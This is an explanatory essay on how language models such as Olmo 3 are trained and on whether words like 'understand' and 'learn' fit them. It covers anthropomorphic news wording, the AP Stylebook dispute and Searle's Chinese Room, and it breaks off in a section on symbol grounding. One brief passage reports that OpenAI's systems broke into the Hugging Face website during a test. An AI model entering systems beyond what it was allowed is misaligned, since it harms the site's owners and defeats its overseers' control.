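# Describing AI systems as understanding and as learning on their own

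## How language models are made, and what understanding and learning can mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots are built on language models. People who use, sell or report on these products often write that a model "understands" a question, or that it "learned" a skill or even "taught itself" one. Such wording is anthropomorphic, meaning that it ascribes human traits to something that is not human.

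Researchers disagree on whether words like "understanding" fit language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" apply such words without reservation, "deflationists" think only statistical or mathematical terms are appropriate, and "indifferentists" think the question doesn't matter as long as the output is good. The dispute is partly about what happens inside the models and partly about what the words mean.

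### What people choose before training

Developers must first choose the training text, the program's design, and its objective, which is the quantity that training should lower or raise. Many companies keep these choices secret. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published all of these choices, along with the data and code, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. The larger of the two model sizes has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the program's output for a given input. It is weaker than the leading commercial systems of 2026, but outsiders can follow every step of how it was made.

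For the text, the team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It used automatic rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then added academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias, and ended with a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76 per cent of that mix, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent. The team chose these proportions partly by training many very small models on different mixtures and using their results to calculate a good one.

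Tokens are the units in which a model handles text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these units and replaces each one with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. The cuts don't have to follow meaning, and here no piece corresponds to "happy".

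Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. It replaces each token's number with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that adjust each one based on the others. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat". Its vector may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the layers may remove the animal features. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

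### One prediction, with numbers

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text that somebody has already written. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model has processed everything through "is". Suppose "Paris" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The other 0.8 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including "a", "located" and "Lyon".

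The training program now computes an error, the loss. The usual formula is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(0.2) = 1.61

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. This measure is called cross-entropy. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives the general formula, which weights the logarithm of the model's probability for each possible continuation by that continuation's probability in the target data. When the text has one actual next token, only the term for that token remains.

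Next comes the correction. Just before the end of its calculation the model has a score for each token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if a given number went up a little. For the score of the correct token, the slope equals its probability minus 1, here −0.8, and the minus sign means that a higher score would reduce the loss. For a wrong token the slope equals that token's own probability, so a rival at 0.1 has a slope of +0.1 and its score ought to fall. From there the program goes backwards through the layers, finds the slope for every parameter, and shifts each one slightly:

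new value = old value − learning rate × slope

This procedure is called gradient descent, and its learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. Suppose that after many steps the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. The loss has fallen to −ln(0.6) = 0.51, and the slope for the correct token's score has shrunk to −0.4, so the same sentence now produces a correction half as strong.

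A jump of that size builds up over many steps, and each step uses many sentences at once. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, each step combined the errors on about 8 million tokens, so the main run of 5.5 trillion tokens took well over half a million steps. The parameters that changed because of the sentence about France are also used in every other prediction.

Programmers specify the layers and their sizes, the formula for the loss, the update rule, and the text filters, and they write the software that spreads the work over hundreds of chips. They do not write the values of the parameters, and nobody types in a rule that the capital of France is Paris. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know exactly what arithmetic the model performs, because they specified it, but still find it hard to tell what any particular parameter is for, because an automatic procedure tuned billions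 of them.

### Post-training and use

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train it further on much smaller and narrower datasets, a stage called post-training. Many now add midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised material such as code, mathematics and written instructions. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion from a mix that included long documents.

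Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. The loss is the same as in the Paris example. Developers commonly compute it only on the response tokens, as in the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), so training improves the model's predictions of the response, not of the request. Developers may then use pairs of better and worse responses to adjust the parameters so that the better kind becomes more probable. In many systems, human raters judge which response is better.

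In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents one such run for a small model from the earlier OLMo 2 family. Each step took 48 prompts, generated a group of 16 responses to each, and compared each response's score with the scores in its group. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers to imitate, only a way to score the model's responses. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

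All of these stages change the parameters that pretraining set. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter on a neutral core, because it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Products often have separate filters as well. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that writes out reasoning before it answers took about 47 days of base training and about nine days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip per hour.

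When someone uses the finished model, its parameters don't change. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, a separate rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the rule always picks the most probable token, the output tends to be cautious and uniform. Allowing some randomness in the choice makes the output more varied.

### What "learn" can mean

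In machine learning, "learn" normally refers to the change in parameters just described. A model has learned that Paris is the capital of France if training has changed its parameters so that it produces the right continuation. The term is decades old and does not imply that the system wanted to know anything.

In-context learning happens during use. If a prompt contains the lines "3 → 7", "5 → 11" and "8 → 17", then "10 →", a capable model will continue with 21 without being told to double the number and add one. The examples improve its performance on the task but don't change any of its parameters, so their effect ends when they are removed from the prompt.

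A chatbot that greets a user by name after three weeks has usually not learned the name in either sense. Lin distinguishes information in the parameters, information in the current input, and information that a product stores elsewhere, such as user profiles and logs, and inserts into the input when it seems relevant. Companies may also use those logs to train a later model, in which case a conversation can affect that model's parameters months afterwards.

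Learning can also mean studying, as people do. A woman who wants to read Portuguese novels notices that she struggles with the verbs, so she buys a grammar, does the exercises and tests herself at the weekend. She has a purpose, knows roughly what she lacks and works to correct it. Neither a change in parameters nor a better answer after three examples amounts to this by itself. Whether an AI system could ever study in this sense depends on whether it could have purposes.

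### What "understand" can mean

"Understanding" has no definition that everyone accepts, as Keller and Eisenmann note. Researchers also have no agreed scientific way to tell a system that understands from one that only appears to, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 in a passage that *Beyond World Models* (2025) reproduces.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, start from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how it fits together, and then show that more exact accounts differ widely. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of real measurements. EQUATION uses Newton's physics to compute the distance as half the acceleration of gravity times the square of the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air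 resistance. Which program understands falling objects better?

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. Someone who counts only the test score will choose LOOK-UP. But LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is not in its table, while EQUATION still works, so a defender of the account can still prefer EQUATION by requiring correct responses over a wide range of cases, including new ones. It is hard to say how wide that range should be. A system that succeeds with objects falling in a vacuum may be able to handle falling objects in general, or only those in a vacuum.

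A model-based account considers a system's internal structure instead. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, whereas LOOK-UP contains only a list of its consequences. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) applies this approach to humans, defining understanding as having a mental model whose structure resembles that of the thing understood. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. It explains why a student can score full marks in an exam without understanding the subject, and why teachers ask what would happen if some detail were different. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) develops a similar account for machines and allows the internal model to be partial and idealised, as scientific models generally are. The model-based account also has a weakness, which is that a structure inside a system might have no effect on what the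 system does. Chen and colleagues remark that we would hesitate to credit a person with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain.

People also use "understand" for consciously grasping a meaning, as when a sentence in a foreign language stops sounding like noise. Chen and colleagues cite the mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The girl can define the word but lacks the experience. They treat experience as a requirement that can be added to either of the other accounts. They observe that this requirement does not readily settle whether LOOK-UP and EQUATION understand, and that science has no accepted way to measure experience. Some philosophers instead add a requirement about history, that a system's word "strawberry" must connect in the right way with actual strawberries.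 Discussions of AI often call that connection grounding.

On any account of understanding, someone who claims that an AI system understands needs to specify which system and what it understands. A model on its own, the same model with a search engine, and the model together with the person who writes its prompts are different systems, and one may understand something that another does not. Understanding English grammar is also different from understanding English poetry. Since understanding comes in degrees, the question of whether a system understands something may not have a yes or no answer.

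### Understanding, agency and consciousness

Something has agency if it acts in pursuit of goals, guided by something like beliefs and intentions, and it is conscious if it has experiences, meaning that it feels like something to be it. People tend to attribute both along with understanding, because all three occur together in a healthy adult.

In other cases, understanding, agency and feeling do not always occur together. A newborn baby feels pain, as nearly everyone now accepts, but understands almost nothing of what is happening around it. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, so on a model-based account it has a little understanding of falling objects, but it pursues no goal and nobody supposes that it feels anything. A chess program chooses moves that help it win, and one may call that a minimal kind of agency without taking a view on whether the program has experiences.

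For language models, this means that evidence for one attribution does not automatically support another. A high score on a medical exam is evidence about a model's ability, but does not show that the model wants the patient to recover. Proof that a model feels nothing would not settle whether it has internal representations of how diseases develop. Lin therefore separates competence at tasks from agency, and would use words such as "belief", "desire" and "intention" only where the writer has specified exactly what function they stand for.

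Some philosophers dispute the separation because they think understanding requires consciousness. Earlier writers mostly dismissed this idea, according to Chen and colleagues, but several recent ones have argued that conscious imagining is essential to understanding. Someone who already knows that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth can understand this far better, or in a different way, after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. If that further understanding depends on the experience of seeing or imagining, a system without consciousness would lack it, however many questions about the Sun it answered correctly.

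## What a sentence about an AI system claims without saying so

Everyday sentences about AI systems often conflate understanding, agency and experience. A news story about a language model that solves mathematics problems might include the sentence "The AI understood the question and taught itself to answer it." This wording suggests much more than that the model produced a good answer, though many readers would take it as a plain report. When wording suggests that a system acts, knows or learns by itself, but the writer never states this, the suggestion is an implicit agency claim.

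### The parts of the sentence

The phrase "the AI" presents the system as one individual, though it could refer to a model, a product built around the model, or loosely the company behind both. Making it the subject of an active verb also gives it a role in the event. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb "says" casts ChatGPT as a speaker. They think such grammar may strengthen an impression of agency without being its real cause. That seems right, since "the acid dissolved the coin" has the same structure and nobody thinks the acid had a plan. The impression also depends a lot on the verb, because we normally expect teaching, unlike dissolving, only from a creature with a mind.

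"Understood" is a success verb, which means it reports a successful attempt. Someone who writes that an AI system understood a question claims that the system interpreted it correctly, and also assumes that the system is the kind of thing that can get a meaning right or wrong. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and it typically survives when the sentence is negated. "The AI did not understand the question" still treats the AI as something that could understand, which is why "my umbrella did not understand the question" sounds like a joke. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie make the same point about "ignore" in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). A system that ignores something sounds like one that could have paid attention. A headline mocking a chatbot's mistake can therefore imply that the chatbot has a mind, just as an admiring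 headline does.

Teaching normally involves a teacher, a learner and a subject, and "taught itself" makes the system both teacher and learner. "The AI was trained to answer the question" also names no developer, but it leaves the reader free to ask who did the training. "Taught itself" implies that the system did. It also calls to mind people who study, like the woman with the Portuguese grammar, who noticed a weakness and chose her own exercises, whereas a language model's developers make such choices for it.

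Even the word "and" implies a sequence, because readers usually assume that a story in the past tense gives events in order. The AI here seems to have read the question, understood it, and then learned how to answer it. But an ordinary chatbot's training ended before the user typed anything.

A writer can withdraw some of these suggestions without contradiction. For example, the writer could add "using 40,000 problems that engineers had selected", and the sentence would still make sense. The writer can therefore answer an objection to "taught itself" by saying that it refers only to the technical sense of "learn", in which parameters change, although many readers will have taken it to mean that no people were involved.

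Leaving the developer out of a sentence can matter a good deal in news reporting. In January 2026 the press was covering the use of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, James Ball (2026) recounts that Newsweek said Grok had apologised, while CNBC said it was fixing lapses in its safeguards. xAI had issued no such statement. Its press office had sent the news agency Reuters its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Grok had produced the apology after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology", and Reuters had at first treated that text as a statement. The headlines presented Grok as sorry and a repair as under way, although xAI, the only party able to make the repair, had not announced one.

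### Two ways to rewrite it

Suppose that the system is a language model which a company trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. A version that restores the people and the procedure might read:

> Engineers at the company trained a language model to predict human-written text. They then ran it on thousands of mathematics problems, used a program to check its answers, and adjusted its parameters to make correct answers more likely. When a user entered this question, the model produced the correct answer.

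This is nearly five times as long as the original, which is a drawback in a headline. "Taught itself" has faults, but it correctly suggests that no engineer wrote down the method of solution, and perhaps that none of them knew one. The longer version loses this, and its reader may well imagine that the engineers put the skill in piece by piece. It also leaves unclear what kind of skill resulted, because it would fit both a model that had memorised thousands of answers and one that had acquired a general method.

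A plain report of performance would be shorter:

> On 100 new questions of this kind, the model gave 91 correct answers.

This wording again leaves out the people involved and where the ability came from. It also drops the predictions that "understood" implies. Someone who hears that a student understood a question expects the student to cope if the teacher rewords it, and to notice if a necessary figure is missing. A score on one kind of question does not support those expectations. Removing "understood" avoids a claim that may be false, but it does not show that the claim is false, and it makes the report less informative if the claim is true. Freire and colleagues likewise separate observable performance from the capacities that may underlie it, and add that psychological descriptions of artificial systems need not all be mistaken.

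Replacing a word with a milder one may change very little about what a sentence claims. A Russian news report, *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (2026), offers "the system correctly interprets the request" as a more neutral wording than "the system understands the task". But interpreting is as much a mental act as understanding, and "correctly" adds the claim that the system succeeded.

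Other writers keep the verb and put it in inverted commas. In *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, the philosopher Fabio Fossa studies how people extend words such as "autonomous", "intelligent" and "creative" from living things to machines. Fossa takes the inverted commas as a sign that people often find the extension unsatisfactory. The marks show that something is wrong with the word, but not what. A writer who puts "understood" in inverted commas may be withdrawing the claim that the system has a mind, the claim that it got the meaning right, or both.

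### McDermott's loop named UNDERSTAND

Computer scientists have worried about this since long before chatbots. Programmers name the parts of their programs, and a good name, or mnemonic, reminds them what a part does. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976), himself an AI researcher, included among the field's bad habits the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what the programmer would like a part to do.

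McDermott's main example is a researcher who gives the name UNDERSTAND to a program's main loop, the code it keeps repeating. If the researcher changes UNDERSTAND to G0034 throughout, the program runs exactly as before. The name is therefore no evidence that the loop understands anything, and a researcher who relies on it has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate. In a passage that Bender and Inie reproduce, McDermott wrote that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." He advised using the name G0034 and then seeing whether the researcher could still persuade anyone that the loop carried out some part of understanding.

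McDermott applied the same test to the way programs of the time stored knowledge. A programmer might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking an item called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program holds only the statement that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". The essay *Truly Part of You* retells this example and observes that there is nothing inside the HAPPINESS item either. It is only a label, and an English-speaking reader supplies its meaning.

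Renaming a loop removes a bad reason for believing that a program understands, but it doesn't affect any good reasons. McDermott held the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", so he allowed that somebody might one day prove that a program understands. In a blog post for programmers, Jocelyn Ireson-Paine explains wishful mnemonics and adds that programs will never imitate abilities like understanding in the way a human has them, but renaming a loop cannot establish that.

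The renaming test reveals less about language models, because their billions of parameters have no English names to remove. Engineers do name some larger parts of the design, such as "attention", the mechanism a transformer uses to adjust each token's vector in light of the others, but the model would run just as well and produce the same text if they called that mechanism G0034. Much of what looked impressive in a 1976 knowledge network came from its labels, whereas people are impressed by the text a chatbot produces. Wishful names now appear more often in descriptions of whole systems and in tests with "understanding" in their titles. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's phrase for the present field, and an online note called *wishful mnemonics* (2023) records that she counted the lure of such names among the common fallacies in thinking about AI.

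### Bender and Inie's replacements

Bender and Inie start from McDermott's phrase. With P. Zukerman, they examined how scientific papers, news articles and company blogs describe AI, and sorted the anthropomorphic wording into eight categories. Glessmer (2026) summarises these in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*. Bender and Inie (2026) also published a guide to alternatives for general readers, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, which treats the first two categories together.

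| Category | Wording they object to | Wording they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, and the products of thinking (two categories) | artificial intelligence; image recognition; hallucination; goal | probabilistic automation; image labeling; undesirable output; success condition |
| Emotion | ChatGPT "struggles"; a user "coaxes" it | none, because they hold that computers have no emotions to report |
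| Communication | prompt; answer; chatbot | text input; output; conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor; co-creator | words for a tool or product that people use, with its function |
| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphors | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

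They recommend that writers describe a system by what people build it or use it to do, and treat people as the ones who act. They suggest saying that a chatbot may be "good for" drafting letters rather than "good at" it, because "good at" implies a skill. They accept that some replacements are long and clumsy, but see an advantage in having to stop and think. By their standard, "The AI understood the question and taught itself to answer it" has at least three faults, because it uses a verb of thinking, treats the output as an act of communication, and credits the system with something its developers did.

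Several of the replacements make claims of their own. "Probabilistic" accurately describes how a language model scores the next token, but it may wrongly suggest that the output is always a matter of chance. "Automation" suggests a task that people had already worked out how to do and then handed over, which fits transcription better than a new mathematical proof. Bender and Inie themselves say that "probabilistic automation" suits many but not all of the things that companies sell as AI. "Conversation simulator" implies that no real conversation takes place, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Their substitute for "AI agent" is "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", whose unpleasant acronym they say they like. "Unverified" would be false of a product that somebody had checked.

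Other replacements change the subject or lose information. "ChatGPT assisted students" implies that the students benefited, but students can use ChatGPT and end up worse off. "Hallucination" usually refers to made-up content that the system presents as fact, while "undesirable output" also covers an insult or an answer in the wrong language. "Data is used in setting model weights" (weights are a kind of parameter) removes the image of a hungry machine but leaves out who used the data. By Bender and Inie's own principle, it should name the company.

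Blunter attempts to play down what AI systems do have the same problem. Metz (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike*, quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman as calling current systems "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". "Hollow" is a claim about what is inside a model, and it needs evidence as much as "understands" does. Suleyman also described the systems as designed to follow instructions, and Glessmer's summary gives following instructions as an example of anthropomorphic wording.

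Bender and Inie argue that even a flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, and they choose words to fit that conclusion. They probably wouldn't mind being told that their vocabulary takes a side. But a reader who rejects the conclusion can fairly complain that "conversation simulator" begs the question just as UNDERSTAND did. "Image labeling" and "automatic transcription" don't have this problem, because people who disagree about machine minds can agree that a system labels images or transcribes speech. They can also agree on who built a system and who is using it.

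### How often journalists write this way

Critics of anthropomorphic wording often say that it is everywhere. Jeanine Aune and Jo Mackiewicz of Iowa State University expected to find the same when they set out to measure it with the linguist Matthew Baker and the English scholar Jordan Smith, in a study published in *Technical Communication Quarterly* in November 2025. According to the university's account, republished in SciTechDaily as *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026), they searched the News on the Web corpus, more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries, for mental verbs used with "AI" or "ChatGPT".

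Such pairings were infrequent. The most common with "AI" was "needs", with 661 instances, and the most common with "ChatGPT" was "knows", with 32. In a corpus of 20 billion words, 661 instances is about one in every 30 million words. But most news is not about AI, so this rate does not show how often such phrases appear in articles about AI. It would be better to compare the pairings with all sentences in which "AI" is the subject of a verb. A search for the two names also misses sentences about "the chatbot", "the model" or "it", and sentences about products with other names.

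The researchers' reading of the instances in context is more useful than the totals. Many uses of "needs" stated a requirement, as in "AI needs large amounts of data", which is no more anthropomorphic than "the car needs gas". Others expressed an obligation on people, as in "AI needs to be trained". Aune observed that the passive voice in many of these shifts responsibility back to humans, though without identifying which ones. A few came closer to describing a person, such as "AI needs to understand the real world". The team concluded that anthropomorphism comes in degrees and that counting verbs cannot measure it.

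The problem is sharpest with "learns", because it is both an everyday word and a technical one. In *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, Mackiewicz told Draisey (2026) that "AI" and forms of "learn" often occurred together, and that some readers would take this to mean learning as a human does while others would understand it quite differently. She therefore thinks strict lists of permitted and forbidden words are a mistake, and advises writers to consider their readers. Aune still favours deliberate wording such as "output text", having heard students refer to ChatGPT with a male pronoun.

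The study is good evidence against the idea that journalists constantly write "AI knows" or "ChatGPT thinks". It covers only news, which editors check, and the researchers suggest that existing guidance from the Associated Press may have kept such phrases rare. They also note that rare phrases could still have a large effect. In *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) found signs that describing AI as an agent leads readers to think of it as one.

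### The AP Stylebook and its critics

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency whose Stylebook guides usage in many newsrooms. Its earlier guidance on AI, announced in Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, advised journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. On 23 September 2026 the AP went further on the Stylebook's X account, writing, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand," and telling writers to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics.

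The post combines an instruction with a factual claim, and neither depends entirely on the other. An editor could ban "understands" because readers take too much from it, without having an opinion on whether AI systems understand. The factual claim covers four verbs and may be true for some but not others, since on some accounts a system could understand a question without feeling or wanting anything.

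The AP also advised journalists to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. The column, by Anika Collier Navaroli, applies this advice to reports that AI agents had "gone rogue" after OpenAI's systems broke into the website Hugging Face during a test. "Going rogue" suggests that something once obedient decided to rebel. To show how odd she finds such terms, Navaroli uses them to describe a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering how the password had worked on an earlier holiday. Davis similarly argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI, so the wording may alarm readers as well as impress them.

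People at three AI companies quickly replied to the post, and Landymore (2026) collected their replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. The companies have an interest in how the press describes AI, but the replies make different arguments, which are worth considering on their merits.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said that AIs "clearly think and understand". He argued that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems that can "autonomously resolve Millennium Problems", a set of famous open questions in mathematics. He was referring to a result that OpenAI claims for its models and that remains controversial. If the result is correct, it would be strong evidence of ability, and anyone who equates understanding with ability would have to take it very seriously. It would not persuade someone who thinks understanding also requires conscious experience. The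 word "autonomously" also makes a claim about agency, because it leaves out the people who built and trained the models. Ball defended only two of the AP's four verbs, and did not say there whether AIs feel or want.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review could say that the robot Optimus Prime from *Transformers* mourns and loves, yet the agency wanted to protect readers from "the computer understands". "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," he wrote. He is right that people can use a word without meaning it literally, as when they say a car doesn't want to start. But his example is weaker than the principle, because filmgoers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, and within the story he really does mourn. People who read that a chatbot understood their medical question have no such convention to rely on, and may believe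 it.

Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". He was objecting to settling an open question by editorial rule, which does not commit him to saying that models understand. The same objection would apply to a style book that told journalists to write that AI systems do think.

Apart from Rozenshtein's protest, the exchange contains three views of the wording. The AP and the deflationists hold that sentences like "the AI understood the question" are false and that writers should stop using them. Dean Ball holds that many of them are true and that avoiding them gives readers a wrong idea of what the systems can do. Shevlin's remark suggests a third view, that the words are a useful way to describe behaviour whether or not they are literally true. Anyone defending the AP's sentence has to name something that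 understanding requires and that language models lack. Dean Ball's defenders have to show that the models have whatever understanding requires, and if they can point only to ability, they have to say why ability is enough. Someone who follows Shevlin can leave that dispute open, but still has to show that mental words help people predict what a system will do, and that readers can tell when a writer does not mean them literally.

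## The case that language models do not understand

Deflationists have argued that language models lack various requirements for understanding, such as a connection between words and things, or being alive. Their best-known argument dates from 1980, more than forty years before ChatGPT.

### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger answer that he did not, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained general information about restaurants.

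Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" claimed that such a program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, rejected both claims. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers as a tool for studying the mind. He added in a note that he was not saying Schank himself held the strong view.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the rules "a program", and the symbols he returns "answers". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.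 He also answers questions about English stories, and people outside the room find both sets of answers equally good.

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The man in the room carries out the whole program.
2. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
3. So carrying out the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
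5. So the computer does not understand Chinese either.

The difference between the two languages is that he knows what the English words mean. Philosophers call the way a thought is about something "intentionality", and Searle holds that manipulating symbols by shape cannot produce it. The computer, he says, "has a syntax but no semantics". He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French better than German, but he holds that the computer has none, and neither do his car and his adding machine.

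Searle considered the brain a machine that thinks, and expected that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. He rejected the idea that the right program would be enough, whatever it ran on. He remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* places this in a wider dispute over functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not the material that plays the role.

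Searle meant his argument to cover every computer program. It applies to a language model even though training sets the model's parameters and nobody writes it a rulebook. After training, a patient person could do the model's arithmetic on paper without knowing what any token stood for.

### Could the whole room understand?

Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that this system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

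This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. An 80-kilogram man, for example, has a brain that weighs less than two kilograms. So even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, something inside him might. His own testimony doesn't settle the question either. If asked in English whether he understands Chinese, he would say no, but if asked in Chinese, he would follow the rules and produce a convincing claim to understand it perfectly.

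Searle anticipated a version of this reply in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. The English one, he said, knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. A defender of the systems reply can answer that the Chinese system, unlike a stomach, may contain something that corresponds to the hamburger and changes when the hamburger burns. Whether language models contain such a thing is a question for research on their internal workings. But Searle was right that his opponents had offered little evidence besides the good answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers are enough.

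The picture of a man with a rulebook may also mislead us about scale. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model does roughly 32 billion multiplications to produce one token. At one multiplication per second, the man would need about a thousand years to do the same, and few people have reliable intuitions about a process that long. Searle would say that scale makes no difference. He imagined a man operating a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argued that this system would not understand Chinese either.

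But a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese any more than a pipe does, and Searle agrees that brains understand. He attributes their understanding to the brain's "causal powers", without identifying which ones matter. He compares asking whether other materials could have these powers to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Biologists can measure the products of photosynthesis, but he gives no comparable way to check a machine for understanding. So his argument gives us a reason to doubt that a program is enough for understanding, but no way to tell whether a particular computer has whatever else is needed.

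### Cameras, dictionaries and the symbol grounding problem

Researchers at Yale offered a different reply, proposing to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of meaning, which hold that a symbol's meaning depends on its causal relations to the things it applies to. Searle first pointed out that the reply concedes his main point, because it adds something to the program. He then imagined his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols. As in his answer to the systems reply, he assumes that if the man in the room doesn't understand something, the robot doesn't either.

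Stevan Harnad gave more weight to the connection with the world in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which asks how someone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. A person who already had another language might just manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, and he compared a purely symbolic computer program to that learner. The program's symbols would have meaning only for the people who read them, like the words in a book.

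He did not think that attaching a camera would solve this, since most of the difficulty lies in picking out the objects that the symbols stand for. He proposed building up from the senses:

- Internal copies of what reaches the senses allow a system to compare two horses and judge how alike they look.
- A filter, mostly learned from experience, keeps only the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else that could be confused with them. The system can then attach the name "horse" to whatever passes the filter.
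- Names that have this support can be combined in descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could then learn what a zebra is without having seen one.

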